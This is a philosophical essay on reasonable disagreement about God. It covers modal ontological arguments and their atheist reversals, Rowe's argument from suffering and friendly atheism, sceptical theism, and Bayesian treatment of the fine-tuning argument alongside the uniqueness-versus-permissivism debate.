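Van Inwagen uses a related principle to argue that no modal ontological argument can take anyone from neutrality to justified belief. As Stacey reports it, the principle is that if a person knows a claim is either necessary or impossible, and is neutral about whether it is true, they should also be neutral about whether it is possible. For example, someone with no idea whether 8,051 is prime should have no idea whether it could be.

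Stacey thinks van Inwagen's conclusion may be hasty. The two credences have to match, but either could be the one that changes. If someone found a good reason to think that God is possible without assuming that God exists, both credences should rise. The same reply works against Rowe, who says in *Alvin Plantinga on the ontological argument* that Plantinga begs the question because his premise is true only if God exists. In every valid argument with one premise, the premise is true only if the conclusion is. To establish the charge, Rowe would have to show that nobody can have a reason to accept the premise without already having a reason to accept the conclusion.

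Pruss (2018) recalls Plantinga remarking that the stalemate between the two arguments may make it seem reasonable to give God's existence a probability of 1/2. This would help theists considerably, because even slight further evidence for God's existence would then make it more likely than not.

But a similar pair of arguments can be made about other beings. The philosopher Michael Tooley describes a being like God in every way except that it is morally vicious. Other philosophers and religious traditions describe an impersonal ultimate reality, which we can suppose is the only thing that exists in every possible world. If a stalemate were enough to give God a probability of 1/2, it would be enough to give each of these 1/2 as well. The three probabilities would then add up to 1.5, even though at most one of the three can exist.

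### Plantinga's claim of rational acceptability

Plantinga did not claim to have proved that God exists. He conceded that some people who understand his premise will reject it, but he saw "nothing contrary to reason or irrational in accepting this premise", and concluded that the argument establishes the "rational acceptability" of theism. He compared the premise to other philosophical principles that people reasonably accept without argument, such as the principle that if two names stand for the same thing, whatever is true of the one is true of the other.

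Oppy answers in *Natural Theology* that an atheist can say all of this too. The atheist starts from the premise that, possibly, no world contains both the evils of our world and an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being. If that is possible, then by S5 it is true, and since our world contains those evils, it contains no such being. Not everyone will accept this premise, but accepting it does not seem irrational. So if Plantinga's argument establishes that theism is rationally acceptable, Oppy's establishes the same for atheism. A theist might insist that only Plantinga's argument *shows* anything, but would then have to explain what "showing" means and why the atheist's argument fails to do it.

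Plantinga could agree that both arguments succeed. He was answering people who call belief in God irrational, and he can answer them without calling atheism irrational. Theists and atheists would then both be reasonable, each with a valid argument from a premise they may rationally accept.

A critic who doubts that the conclusion is rationally acceptable will doubt the same of the premise, as with "either God exists or 2 + 2 = 5". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that theists have little use for the argument either, since those who accept its premise already think it rational to do so. The argument does establish that a person has adequate support for God's possibility if and only if they have adequate support for God's existence.

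"Not irrational" may also be a weaker standard than "reasonable" in the evidential sense, which requires supporting evidence. The most promising evidence for either possibility premise is that it seems true on reflection. Stacey cites William Wainwright's suggestion that someone might find God's possibility intuitively plausible without having any such intuition about God's existence. If such impressions are evidence, the argument would give that person a new reason to believe in God. The reverse argument would equally give a new reason for atheism to someone who found it evident that there might have been no God.

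### Attempts to break the symmetry

According to Schmid's survey, also called *Modal Ontological Arguments*, a symmetry breaker in favour of theism must identify a feature that counts as evidence that a claim is possible, show that "God exists" has that feature, and show that "God does not exist" lacks it. Most of the difficulty is in the third task.

Leibniz held that we may presume any being to be possible until someone proves otherwise. Robert Adams replied that we could just as well presume that any being might not have existed. Van Inwagen illustrates the difficulty with a "knowno", a being who knows that there is no God. By Leibniz's rule, we may presume that a knowno is possible. But nobody can know something false, so any world with a knowno in it has no God, and if such a world is possible, the reverse argument concludes that God does not exist. The rule therefore lets us presume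 both that God is possible and that a knowno is possible, though these cannot both be true. Appeals to what we can conceive run into the same problem, since people seem able to conceive of a world without God.

Pruss has argued from mystical experience that a maximally great being is possible. He starts from the claim that some mystics seem to have experienced such a being, and adds a principle he finds in the eighth-century Indian philosopher Śaṃkara: whatever really appears to someone in experience is at least possible, even if the experience is misleading. Yujin Nagasawa doubts that an experience could be that specific. A being that was missing from just one remote possible world would not be maximally great, and it is hard to see how a mystic could tell the two apart. Other mystics, including many Buddhists, seem to have experienced an ultimate reality that is not a supreme being, and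 Śaṃkara's principle would imply that this is possible too.

Joshua Rasmussen starts from the more general principle that properties which differ only in degree tend to be either all possible or all impossible. Some degrees of value are clearly possible, so if maximal greatness is a degree of value, it is probably possible too. Rasmussen offers this only as evidence, which other considerations could outweigh. Critics reply that the same principle supports the possibility of things that exclude God. One is a being that is the source of everything else and is perfect except that it cannot perform some trivial task. Another is a world of unlimited badness, which a good God would presumably not allow. Rasmussen has answered the first example, and his critics have responded. Even if his principle is reliable for ordinary properties, it is far from clear that it extends to unlimited perfection.

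Nagasawa tries to make God's possibility true by definition. He defines God as the being with the best *possible* combination of knowledge, power and goodness. Such a being is possible, provided that one combination is better than all the others. But this definition doesn't guarantee that the being is much like God. If naturalism is true, the greatest possible being might be a highly intelligent animal. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the being exists in every possible world, which the argument requires. Millican (2023) also argues, in *Nagasawa's Maximal God and the Ontological Argument*, that this version fails.

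In 2022, James Henry Collin took a different approach and tried to undermine the atheist's premise, with an argument that Schmid sets out in *Symmetry's revenge*. Many philosophers think a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg, so a coherent story in which she did would still describe something impossible. To know what was possible for her, we first have to find out which sperm and egg she actually came from. Collin thinks the atheist is in a similar position. If there might have been no perfect being, then the physical things around us do not depend on one by nature. Neither a coherent story nor a complete physical description of the world can establish this. Collin thinks the theist's premise involves no such commitment, since God could exist without having made these things.

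Schmid has two replies. First, a perfect being would surely be the source of everything else that exists, and traditional theists hold that nothing could exist without God. The theist's premise therefore implies that physical things do depend on God by nature, and coherent stories cannot establish that either. Second, the theist's premise implies that physical things do not depend by nature on some imperfect being, such as an angel-like mind, that is the only necessary being. Physics does not rule out such a being, and the atheist does not need to rule it out. These replies are hard for a traditional theist to resist, because Collin's argument works only if God might not have been the source of everything.

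The latest debate is about whether the symmetry depends on S5. Pruss noticed that the reverse argument doesn't need it. The atheist can argue that if God exists, God exists necessarily; that there might have been no God, so God does not exist necessarily; and that God therefore does not exist. The theist's argument still needs a rule for inferring "true" from "possibly necessary", although a weaker rule than S5 is enough. Pruss at first thought that this gave the atheist's argument a slight advantage among people unsure of S5. He then reflected that an argument with so few steps from premise to conclusion is more open to the charge of begging the question. In a comment, he suggested that if the atheist's argument is a bit stronger, the stalemate might leave the probability that God exists at about 0.45 instead of 1/2.

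Peter Fritz, Tien-Chun Lo and Schmid have used this asymmetry to argue that weaker logics favour atheism. Rutten replies in *Symmetry Regained or Asymmetry Reversed* (2025) that theists can change their other premise too. The new premise is that, necessarily, if there is no God, then God is impossible. Together with the premise that God is possible, this implies that God exists, even in the weaker logics. Rutten supports the new premise with a theory on which something is possible only if something has the power to bring it about, directly or through a chain of other things. In a world without God, nothing could bring God about, so God would be impossible there.

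But this doesn't make it any easier to support the claim that God is possible. On Rutten's new premise, God is possible only if God exists, so a person's credences in the two claims must again be equal. And if the theist also grants, as Rutten proposes, that God might not have existed, the theist has to give up the idea that God exists in every possible world, and so the idea that God is maximally great in Plantinga's sense.

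The atheist may have a better symmetry breaker. Schmid's survey describes a being whose whole life is suffering so horrific that nobody could be morally permitted to create a world containing it. If such a life is possible, a maximally great being is not, because the maximally great being would also exist in that world and would have done wrong by creating it. Many people may find the possibility of such a life more evident than that of a maximally great being. A theist who is more confident that God is possible will conclude that such a life is impossible, however easy it is to imagine.

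## Rowe's argument from suffering and the theist's reversal of it

William Rowe's argument from suffering is still one of the most widely discussed arguments for atheism. Rowe, an American philosopher, published it in 1979 in the same paper as his defence of friendly atheism. He argued that the suffering we know of makes it reasonable to believe that there is no God. This claim is weaker than the one others had tried to prove, that God's existence is logically incompatible with any evil. Their project lost most of its support after Plantinga argued that God might permit evil for the sake of free will. Rowe also explained how a theist could reasonably resist his argument by reversing it.

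### The fawn in the forest fire

Rowe imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a distant forest and starting a fire. The fire traps a fawn and burns it horribly, and the fawn lies in agony for several days before it dies. Let us call suffering *pointless* if an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented it without losing some greater good or permitting something equally bad or worse. Rowe's argument is then:

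1. Some suffering is pointless.
2. If God exists, no suffering is pointless.
3. So God does not exist.

The second premise comes from an ordinary moral thought. Good parents let a doctor give their child a painful injection, but only because they have no painless way to protect the child. An all-powerful being would have many more options, so if it were perfectly good, it would permit only suffering that it could not prevent without losing a greater good or allowing something at least as bad. Rowe thought theists and atheists should agree on this, and many theists do. Van Inwagen is an exception because he thinks God may have had to set an arbitrary limit on how much suffering to allow, in which case slightly less would have served God's purposes just as well.

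The first premise is the contested one. Rowe supports it by looking for a good that might justify the fawn's suffering and failing to find one. Nobody's misuse of free will caused the fire, and the fawn has no moral character to develop through hardship. Eternal life with God would be a great good, but it doesn't seem to require that a fawn burn. In *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, Rowe (2006) also finds it baffling that an all-powerful being would need the fawn to suffer for five days instead of four, or one, or none.

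Rowe granted that this does not prove the fawn's suffering was pointless, but he thought it made it reasonable to believe so. His argument also did not depend on the fawn alone. The first premise is false only if *every* instance of intense suffering in the history of people and animals was unavoidable in the relevant sense, which Rowe found beyond belief.

### Turning the argument round

A theist can accept the second premise and argue in the opposite direction:

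1. God exists.
2. If God exists, no suffering is pointless.
3. So no suffering is pointless.

Rowe called this move the G. E. Moore shift, after the English philosopher who used it against scepticism. Sceptics argued that knowledge requires certainty, and that we therefore know nothing about the world outside our minds. Moore replied that he was surer of having a pencil in his hand than of any theory about what knowledge requires, so he rejected the sceptics' theory.

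Both arguments about suffering are valid, so validity cannot tell us which to accept. Suppose someone is certain of the shared premise. They must then regard God's existence and pointless suffering as incompatible, and their credences in two incompatible claims can add up to at most 1:

P(God exists) + P(some suffering is pointless) ≤ 1

A theist might have a credence of 0.8 that God exists and 0.2 that some suffering is pointless, while an atheist might have credences of 0.2 and 0.8. Both sets of credences are coherent, and each person can offer a valid argument from a premise they find likely to a conclusion they find equally likely.

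The total can also be less than 1, because there might be neither a God nor any pointless suffering. Even if there is no God, all suffering might happen to be such that an all-powerful being could not have avoided it without a comparable loss. Someone who gives this possibility 0.1 could have a credence of 0.5 in God and 0.4 in pointless suffering. In the ontological arguments, by contrast, credences in the two possibility premises had to add up to exactly 1. Doubt about the shared premise can also let the total exceed 1, as doubt about S5 did for those arguments.

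The limit matters most to people who find both sides plausible. Someone who is certain of the shared premise, and who at first gives 0.7 to God's existence and 0.7 to pointless suffering, has to lower the total by at least 0.4. As with the two possibility premises, logic does not determine which credence should fall.

### When the reversal begs the question

The theist's reversal starts from the disputed claim that God exists. This may look like cheating, but Rowe's argument also starts from a premise that the other side will doubt. *Not Skeptical Theism, but Trusting Theism* (McClellan 2016) sensibly proposes that the reversal succeeds if the person making it has a better case for denying Rowe's conclusion than the opponent has for one of the premises.

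A theist therefore needs grounds for believing in God that do not assume that no suffering is pointless. Rowe mentioned the traditional arguments for God, religious experience, and the claim that theism explains various things we observe. A theist can use the shift without begging the question if one of these is strong enough, but not if they believe in God only because "everything happens for a reason," since they would then be assuming what the shift is supposed to establish. An atheist would make the same mistake by calling the fawn's suffering pointless only because there is no God to give it a point.

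The theist must weigh any independent grounds for believing in God against the suffering. Suppose the arguments for God would justify a credence of 0.8 in someone who had never heard of pain. On learning of it, that person cannot keep the 0.8 and deduce that all pain has a point. The theist must use in the shift the credence that remains after weighing all the evidence, including how hard it is to find a reason for the fawn's agony.

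Pouivet (2015), in *Atheists and Believers*, raises the worry that the shift would protect any belief, however ridiculous. Someone who believes in a gigantic conspiracy could start from that belief and conclude that all the evidence against it is misleading. The test above deals with this case, since the conspiracy theorist has poor grounds for the starting point and the shift cannot improve them. But Pouivet also notes that Moore started from ordinary beliefs that hardly anyone doubts, such as having two hands, whereas many people doubt that God exists. Moore could perhaps do without an argument for his starting point, but a theist who uses the shift has to say more about what supports the belief that God exists.

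### Three attitudes an atheist can take

An atheist who finds Rowe's argument convincing still has to decide what to think of people who reject it. Rowe distinguished three positions:

- **Unfriendly atheism:** no one is rationally justified in believing that God exists.
- **Indifferent atheism:** the atheist has no opinion about whether any theist is justified.
- **Friendly atheism:** some theists are rationally justified in believing that God exists.

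Rowe chose the friendly position. To show that it is consistent, he imagined that your friends see you off on a flight to Hawaii. Hours later they hear that the plane has crashed at sea, and after a day of searching nobody has found a survivor. They are justified in believing that you are dead. You are not justified in believing this, because you are alive and floating in your life vest. You can see that their belief is false but still reasonable for them to hold.

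Friendliness is easy in this case because the people involved have different evidence. An atheist can be friendly in the same way toward a thirteenth-century theist who knew nothing of modern science. Rowe also wanted to be friendly toward some of his contemporaries, including people who know the usual grounds for belief and disbelief. He admitted that this begins to look paradoxical. If a theist has all of the atheist's grounds, and those grounds support atheism, how can the theist be justified in rejecting it?

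Rowe answered with another example. Suppose I add up a long list of numbers three times and get the same total each time. I tell you this, so you have more or less the same evidence for my answer as I do. You then add up the list twice on a calculator and get a different total both times. I know that the calculator is damaged, but you don't. I can reasonably believe that my total is right and that you are justified in thinking it wrong, because your grounds are weaker than you have reason to suspect. In the same way, an atheist might think that the grounds for theism are weaker than some theists are justified in believing.

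### Disclosing the defect

In *Friendly Atheism*, the atheist philosopher Martin (1996) objects that the calculator case does not involve shared evidence, because you have my evidence about the sum but lack my evidence about the calculator. I could end your justification simply by telling you about the damage. Martin adds that atheists have long been telling theists about the supposed defects in their arguments, in books that anyone can read. Because these criticisms are so easy to find, he thinks theists who ignore them are not justified. He concludes that Rowe's friendly atheism is implausible and perhaps incoherent.

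Martin's example, a more complicated version of the plane crash, shows how friendliness can survive while only one party knows of a defect. But he concludes too quickly that theists must now accept the defect because atheists have announced it. If I tell you that your calculator is damaged, you might have reason to doubt me. You could test it on sums whose answers you already know, and if it got them all right, you could reasonably go on trusting it.

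Theists who have read the criticisms of their arguments are often in a similar position. They know the alleged defect, have examined it, and do not think it is a defect. But they have no equivalent of the known sums, because theists and atheists share no list of correct answers about God against which to test their ways of judging arguments. The original disagreement about God has become a disagreement about how good certain arguments are, and friendliness remains justified after disclosure only if people can reasonably disagree about that too.

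### Sceptical theism

In 1982 Rowe taught a summer seminar for college teachers, and one of them, Stephen Wykstra, stayed on for about two weeks afterwards to keep discussing the problem of evil with him. Wykstra's 1984 paper led to what philosophers now call sceptical theism. In *Skeptical Theism*, Perrine and Wykstra (2017) say that sceptical theists make two main claims. The first is that if God exists, we should not expect to understand God's reasons for permitting many of the evils we see. The second is that this undermines many arguments from evil. An atheist could accept both claims, since neither implies that God exists.

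Wykstra objected to the step from "we can see no good that justifies this suffering" to "there probably is none". He later called such steps "noseeum inferences", after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. Some of these inferences are good. If you look into a garage and see no dog or fleas, you can conclude that there is no dog, but not that there are no fleas, because you would probably not have seen them even if they were there. Wykstra's general principle is roughly that not seeing something is a reason to think it absent only if you would probably have seen it had it been there.

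He then argued that God's reasons are more like fleas than like dogs. Compared with God's wisdom, ours is like that of a one-month-old baby, who cannot understand why its parents let it suffer certain pains. If God had a purpose for the fawn's suffering, we would probably not see it. So we should expect not to see a purpose whether or not there is one.

Rowe accepted the principle about noticing things but denied that it counted against him. God would certainly know of goods that we do not, but it doesn't follow that God permits suffering for the sake of these goods, or that they would stay hidden from us once they came about. They would presumably benefit those who had suffered, and we might expect to know about that. Wykstra's conclusion is more plausible if the goods lie in an afterlife or at the end of the world, as many Christians believe. But Rowe pointed out that theism alone does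 not imply this. He called the claim that an all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly good being exists "restricted" theism, and the claim with further religious doctrines added "expanded" theism.

A theist may avoid the difficulty Rowe raised by adding doctrines to restricted theism, but must then defend a less probable view. If someone has a credence of 0.5 in restricted theism, and thinks a certain doctrine about the afterlife is 60% likely if restricted theism is true, their credence in the two together can be only 0.3. Wykstra answered that hidden purposes are already implicit in the idea of God, in which case expecting them does not make theism less probable.

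Rowe also turned the comparison with parents against Wykstra. When small children are in hospital and cannot understand why, loving parents stay and reassure them. But many people have suffered terribly without any sense that God was with them. "Unlike the good parents, God has been on holiday for centuries," Rowe wrote. This moves the argument from fawns to people, who could at least understand the reassurance. It also helps with a weakness in the original argument, since it raises the question of why God is silent about the suffering, as well as whether God has a hidden reason for it.

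The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains how Rowe used this point in a probabilistic version of the argument. If there is no God, then no good we know of justifies God in permitting anything, so the probability that we know of no such good is 1. If God exists, Rowe thought the probability was at most a half, because God would tell us the reason or at least comfort us. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely worlds, fifty with a God and fifty without. We would know of no such good in all fifty godless worlds but, if the probability is a half, in only twenty-five of the others. Someone who started with a credence of 0.5 in God should therefore lower it to 25/75, or 1/3. If the probability given God's existence is instead 90%, as a sceptical theist might suggest, the credence should fall only to 45/95, or about 0.47. Sceptical theists reply that God's silence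 may also serve some hidden good, so we cannot tell that the probability is low.

### What each side conceded

By 2006 Rowe had come to think the sceptical theists had a serious objection. If we infer that *no* good justifies the fawn's suffering because no good *we know of* does, we are assuming that the goods we know of are a representative sample of all goods. A gardener who has grown only habaneros should not draw conclusions about every kind of hot pepper, and we have no obvious way to compare the goods we know of with the rest. Rowe wrote that his confidence in the inference had been "somewhat diminished", and he conceded that the comparison with parents did not refute the objection. He still thought that horrendous evils are evidence against God.

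Rowe also argued that sceptical theism is dangerous for theists. Many Christians expect God to give the faithful eternal life, partly because a perfectly good being would surely want to. But if we don't know which goods there are and what they require, we don't know whether God will do this either. For all we know, redeeming Satan and the other fallen angels would be a greater good, and God could achieve it only by letting faithful human beings perish. Christians may reply that God has revealed otherwise, though Rowe thought this would not help philosophers who lack the revelation. Johnson (2003), in *From Friendly Atheism to Friendly Natural Theology*, raises a similar objection to the comparison with a baby. If we understand God's reasons no better than a one-month-old understands its parents, we can hardly expect to find good arguments for God in the natural world.

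Wykstra also weakened his position. In 1984 he had maintained that inscrutable suffering is no evidence against theism, but in 1996, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he called this claim "reckless". He now allowed that, leaving aside any evidence for God, suffering significantly supports atheism, but not enough to justify an agnostic in becoming an atheist. The example of the hundred worlds shows how both claims could be true. The credence in theism falls substantially, from 1/2 to 1/3, but the resulting credence of 2/3 in atheism may be too low for belief.

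This exchange is a better model of informed disagreement than the calculator example. Each philosopher pointed out a fault in the other's reasoning, each accepted part of the criticism, and neither changed sides. Rowe's concession also weakens the case for unfriendly atheism, because an atheist who admits that the crucial inference is less secure than it once seemed has less reason to regard everyone who rejects it as unreasonable.

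### Can a theist be friendly in return?

McClellan matches Rowe's three kinds of atheist with three kinds of theist, all of whom think Rowe's argument is unsound. A friendly theist holds that non-theists can still be justified in accepting it, an unfriendly theist denies this, and an indifferent theist takes no position. Most sceptical theists are unfriendly by these definitions. They argue from considerations anyone can appreciate that inscrutable suffering is not good enough evidence of pointless suffering, so in their view an atheist who accepts the argument has misjudged the evidence. They could still think an atheist reasonable on other grounds, since the definitions concern only this argument.

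McClellan thinks theists have no need to be unfriendly. Suppose a theist has strong grounds for trusting God that others cannot be expected to share. She concludes by the Moore shift that no suffering is pointless. Since much suffering has no point that anyone can see, she infers that human beings must be poor judges of God's reasons. This is the sceptical theist's view of our limitations, but she infers it from God's existence. An atheist who lacks her grounds has no reason to draw the same conclusions and may be justified in accepting Rowe's argument. McClellan compares the theist to someone who gives a loved one the benefit of the doubt over questionable behaviour without expecting strangers to do the same.

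He argues that theists need this "trusting theism" even if the sceptical theists are right. A theist with a credence of 0.8 that God exists can have a credence of at most 0.2 that some suffering is pointless. Not knowing God's reasons would justify having no firm view about whether the fawn's suffering was pointless, but it would not justify so low a credence. To be confident that all suffering has a point, a theist must have positive grounds for believing in God, and so must use the Moore shift or something like it.

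The danger is what McClellan calls overtrusting, since someone who trusts a friend despite mounting evidence against them may be loyal but may also be a dupe. McClellan considers this a very serious threat to the rationality of theism and does not claim to have removed it. But he argues that trusting theism has limits. Nobody would have good reason to trust God in a world of nothing but perpetual misery, so some possible suffering would count decisively against it. The philosopher Ian Wilks complains that sceptical theists cannot easily say the same, because they set no limit to how inscrutable God's purposes might be.

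Pouivet doubts that mutual friendliness of Rowe's sort is worth having. He compares Rowe's friendly atheist to a teacher who sees that a student has done as well as he can, or to parents who let a child keep believing in Santa Claus. A theist could be equally condescending and say that atheists overrate their arguments through no fault of their own. The comparison is a little harsh, since Rowe thought that justified theists might be informed and intelligent. But it shows what is unsatisfying about the calculator case, in which the person with the faulty machine is reasonable only because she doesn't know something important.

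Pouivet contrasts Rowe's view with that of John Greco, who proposed a friendlier theism in 2008. Greco holds that belief in God can be rational for some people and disbelief rational for others, and that neither group need be making a mistake in reasoning. He compares knowing God to knowing a person, since two people can know different things about a third because only one of them has met her. This view is generous to atheists, but it again relies on a difference in evidence, and an atheist will dispute that the theist has met God.

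### Friendliness when the evidence is shared

Some philosophers have tried to be friendly without supposing that the other side is missing something. Johnson thinks that theists and atheists can have the same evidence and still reasonably disagree about what best explains it. When he and his wife came home to a broken vase, they blamed the cats, and hardly anyone would seriously prefer to blame an earthquake or a burglar. But people's judgements differ when the possible explanations are about equally plausible, when there is too little information, or when the question requires expertise or intellectual abilities that some people lack. Johnson thinks all three conditions occur in arguments about God. He compares these arguments to hard legal cases, in which there may be a right answer even though reasonable judges disagree.

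These conditions do more to explain why people disagree than to show that both sides are reasonable. If a car will not start, and a dead battery and a blown fuse seem equally likely, the sensible response is to suspend judgement until someone has looked. If people disagree because some lack the relevant expertise, those who lack it may not be justified in holding a firm opinion. To defend belief on both sides, Johnson needs cases in which the same evidence makes one explanation look clearly better to some people and a different one look clearly better to others, and neither group has misjudged the evidence. Hard legal cases may be like that, but that claim is as controversial as the same claim about disputes over God.

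Jonbäck (2015), in *How to Be a Very Friendly Atheist Indeed*, thinks that an atheist can regard even the most intellectually careful theists as rational and blameless. His first reason is that people may have no voluntary control over whether they believe in God. That would excuse them from blame, but it would not show that their evidence supports the belief. His second reason is that we often work out what knowledge is by starting from clear examples of it. Someone who grows up among theists may reasonably come to regard God's existence as one of these examples, even while knowing of good arguments for atheism. This reason comes closer to showing that the belief is reasonable given the person's evidence. But it would also make many other beliefs reasonable for people who grow up with them, so Jonbäck's atheist may have to regard those people as rational too.

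Cockayne and Warman, in *The Will Not to Believe*, look for the difference in people's passions instead. They borrow from the philosopher William James, who argued that when evidence cannot settle a momentous question and we cannot avoid choosing, we may choose based on our hopes and fears. James's readers usually apply this to belief in God, but Cockayne and Warman argue that it works for atheists too. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, wrote that he hopes there is no God. An atheist and a theist could then have the same evidence but different passions, and each could accept that the other is entitled to their belief. This avoids Rowe's paradox, but Cockayne and Warman argue only that these beliefs are morally permissible, not that they are reasonable in the evidential sense.

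Rowe defended friendly atheism again in *Friendly atheism revisited* (2010). In *Rowe's Friendly Atheism and the Epistemology of Religious Disagreement*, Bogosian (2018) draws from Rowe's view a principle on which two peers can each stand by what they think their total evidence supports, and so reasonably disagree. The main objection comes from the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any claim. Bogosian thinks further considerations can answer it. If they cannot, an atheist who thinks the shared evidence supports atheism will have to agree with Feldman that a theist with exactly the same evidence is not reasonable, and can be friendly only to theists whose evidence is different.

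## The fine-tuning argument: the same evidence, different starting probabilities

The fine-tuning argument is a good test of the uniqueness thesis, because a theist and an atheist can agree on exactly how strongly it supports theism and still disagree about whether God exists.

The argument starts from the constants of physics, such as the strength of gravity and the mass of the electron. Physicists have to measure these numbers because no accepted theory predicts them, and some seem to lie within a narrow range that permits life. The cosmological constant, for example, affects how fast the universe expands. If it had been much larger, matter would have spread out too quickly to form galaxies and stars, and life would probably have had nowhere to begin. In outline, the argument is:

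1. If God exists, it is not very surprising that the constants permit life, since God may well have wanted living things.
2. If God does not exist, it is very surprising, since the constants could have had many other values and nothing favoured these.
3. So the constants are evidence for theism and against atheism.

The third step relies on the principle that evidence favours whichever of two claims makes it more probable. The conclusion doesn't establish how probable God's existence is given the constants.

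### The disputed premises

Some critics of the second premise suspect that the constants could not have been different, and that a future theory will show why. Others say that we have observed only one universe and so have no basis for calling any value of a constant probable or improbable.

The best-known reply is that our universe may be one of a vast number with different constants. Some of these would probably permit life, and living things could only find themselves in one that did. This possibility can weaken the argument even for an atheist who isn't sure there is a multiverse. Suppose someone thinks that, if there is no God, there is a 30% chance of a multiverse varied enough to include a universe that permits life. The probability of life-permitting constants somewhere, given atheism, is then at least 0.3. Since no probability can exceed 1, such constants can be at most 1/0.3, or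 about 3.3, times as likely given theism, however improbable they would be in a single universe.

Defenders of the argument answer that our evidence is that *this* universe permits life, and they argue that other universes would not make this more likely. In their comparison, if you walk into a casino and see someone roll a double six, you should not conclude that people have been rolling dice there all evening. Supporters of the multiverse think the comparison fails because you could have walked in on any roll, but nobody could have observed a universe without life.

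The first premise depends on what God would want. A perfectly good being might value creatures that can love and make choices, but might also be content to exist alone, or to create only angels, who don't need a physical universe. This is a particular difficulty for sceptical theists, who think God's reasons are largely beyond our understanding.

### Bayes' rule and two starting points

Suppose two people, Ruth and Sam, agree on all of this. Both think life-permitting constants have a probability of 0.5 if God exists and 0.05 if not, a ratio of ten to one. They can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change their minds.

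The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. To take account of new evidence, multiply the old odds by the number of times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Where T is theism, A is atheism and E is the evidence:

P(T given E) / P(A given E) = [P(T) / P(A)] × [P(E given T) / P(E given A)]

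The rule works because learning E rules out every possibility in which E is false. The remaining possibilities in which theism is true have a total probability of P(T) × P(E given T), those in which atheism is true have a total probability of P(A) × P(E given A), and the new odds are the first total divided by the second.

Ruth and Sam also each need a prior, which is their credence in theism before considering the constants. Ruth's is 0.5 and Sam's is 0.01.

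| | Prior | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10/11, or about 0.91 |
| Sam | 0.01 | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 10/109, or about 0.09 |

Ruth is now a fairly confident theist and Sam is still an atheist, though neither has miscalculated. Sam can sincerely call fine-tuning good evidence for God, since it multiplied his credence by about nine.

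Enough evidence of this kind would bring their credences close together. Two more independent pieces of the same strength would raise Sam's to about 0.91 and Ruth's to 0.999. But in practice the priors still matter, because some other evidence, such as suffering, seems to count against theism, and people rarely agree on such exact figures.

Different evidence about suffering or religious experience could easily explain their different priors. But if they have all the same evidence and have always agreed on how strongly each piece counts, they can disagree now only if they disagreed before they had any evidence. Some philosophers would settle these starting probabilities by giving more credence to simpler theories, though theists and atheists dispute which of their theories is simpler. If nothing settles them, 0.5 and 0.01 might both be reasonable.

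### Lefty and Righty

Feldman's defence of the uniqueness thesis starts with a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did. She knows that only one of them can be guilty. Feldman thinks she should suspend judgement rather than believe either is guilty, because the evidence against each suspect is also evidence that the other is innocent. It would also make no sense for her to believe that Lefty is guilty while regarding the opposite conclusion as reasonable, since she can infer from Lefty's guilt that Righty is innocent.

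The order in which she hears the evidence does not matter either, because, as Feldman remarks, the principles of rational belief "do not include a law of inertia". If she had already concluded that Lefty was guilty, she would have to give up that belief on hearing the comparable evidence against Righty.

He takes the example to support the uniqueness thesis about belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. Others apply the thesis to credences and hold that the evidence justifies at most one exact credence. On that version, Ruth and Sam cannot both be right about their priors.

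The example is convincing, but it involves evenly balanced evidence, and a philosopher can agree that the detective should suspend judgement without accepting the general thesis, as Jackson (2026) does in *The Case for Epistemic Options*. Ruth and Sam's case is different because neither of them thinks the evidence about God is balanced. A closer comparison would be two detectives who disagree about whether Lefty's embezzlement is a better sign of guilt than Righty's suspected affair. Feldman replies that each detective would need a reason for weighing the clues that way.

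### Belief by pill

Roger White, another defender of uniqueness, argued in 2005 that permitted beliefs would be arbitrary. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, describes White's main example. Suppose a body of evidence permits both belief and disbelief in a claim. You can either study the evidence and reach a conclusion, or take one of two pills at random. One pill would make you believe the claim and the other would make you disbelieve it.

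Studying the evidence seems a better way to find the truth than taking the pill. But if belief and disbelief are both rational responses to the evidence, either method will give you a rational belief. White challenges permissivists, who deny the uniqueness thesis, to explain why studying the evidence is any better.

The example can make Ruth uncomfortable even if she has never taken a pill. If Sam's prior is as reasonable as hers, it may seem just luck that she started with 0.5 and became a theist.

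### Different priors and different standards

Oppy thinks it is almost a platitude that some people reasonably believe a claim that others reasonably deny. He attributes such disagreement not only to priors but also to blind spots, different evidence, and getting the same evidence in a different order. Against Feldman's remark about inertia, he suggests that order could matter even to perfectly rational people if they could not keep all the evidence in mind at once. But he also thinks that perfectly rational people who received the same evidence in the same order could still disagree because of their priors. He allows that there may be severe limits on which priors are reasonable, but sees no reason to think that only one set is.

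This puts the burden of proof on defenders of uniqueness, and Schoenfield tries to show how heavy that burden is. If uniqueness applies to credences, your evidence requires one exact credence between 0 and 1 in the claim that there are more than three hundred elephants in the world, and it is mysterious what could make that number correct. There would also have to be an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that you must see before you may believe that all ravens are black. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would settle such numbers, but Schoenfield thinks he failed. Likewise, if 0.01 is too low a prior probability for God's existence, there should be some principle that Sam has broken.

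Permissivists have a similar problem. If they accept both 0.5 and 0.01 as reasonable priors, they need to say whether 0.001 is reasonable too. Forrester (2024) argues in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* that permissivists must explain which cases are permissive and why, and that they cannot avoid this by saying the boundary is vague or unknown.

In Schoenfield's version of permissivism, what a person should believe depends partly on their standards of reasoning. These standards determine which attitude to take toward a claim given a body of evidence, and people regard their own standards as a good guide to the truth. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standards are their priors and their judgements about how likely each piece of evidence would be. More than one set of standards can be reasonable, but no single set yields both belief and disbelief in the same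 claim from the same evidence.

This gives her an answer to White. Suppose Sally is an atheist because of the problem of evil and because she prefers theories that posit fewer things. A pill that changed her belief but not her standards might leave her with a belief that conflicts with her standards. A pill that also changed her standards would replace them with ones she now considers less likely to lead to the truth. Either way, she has a reason to study the evidence instead.

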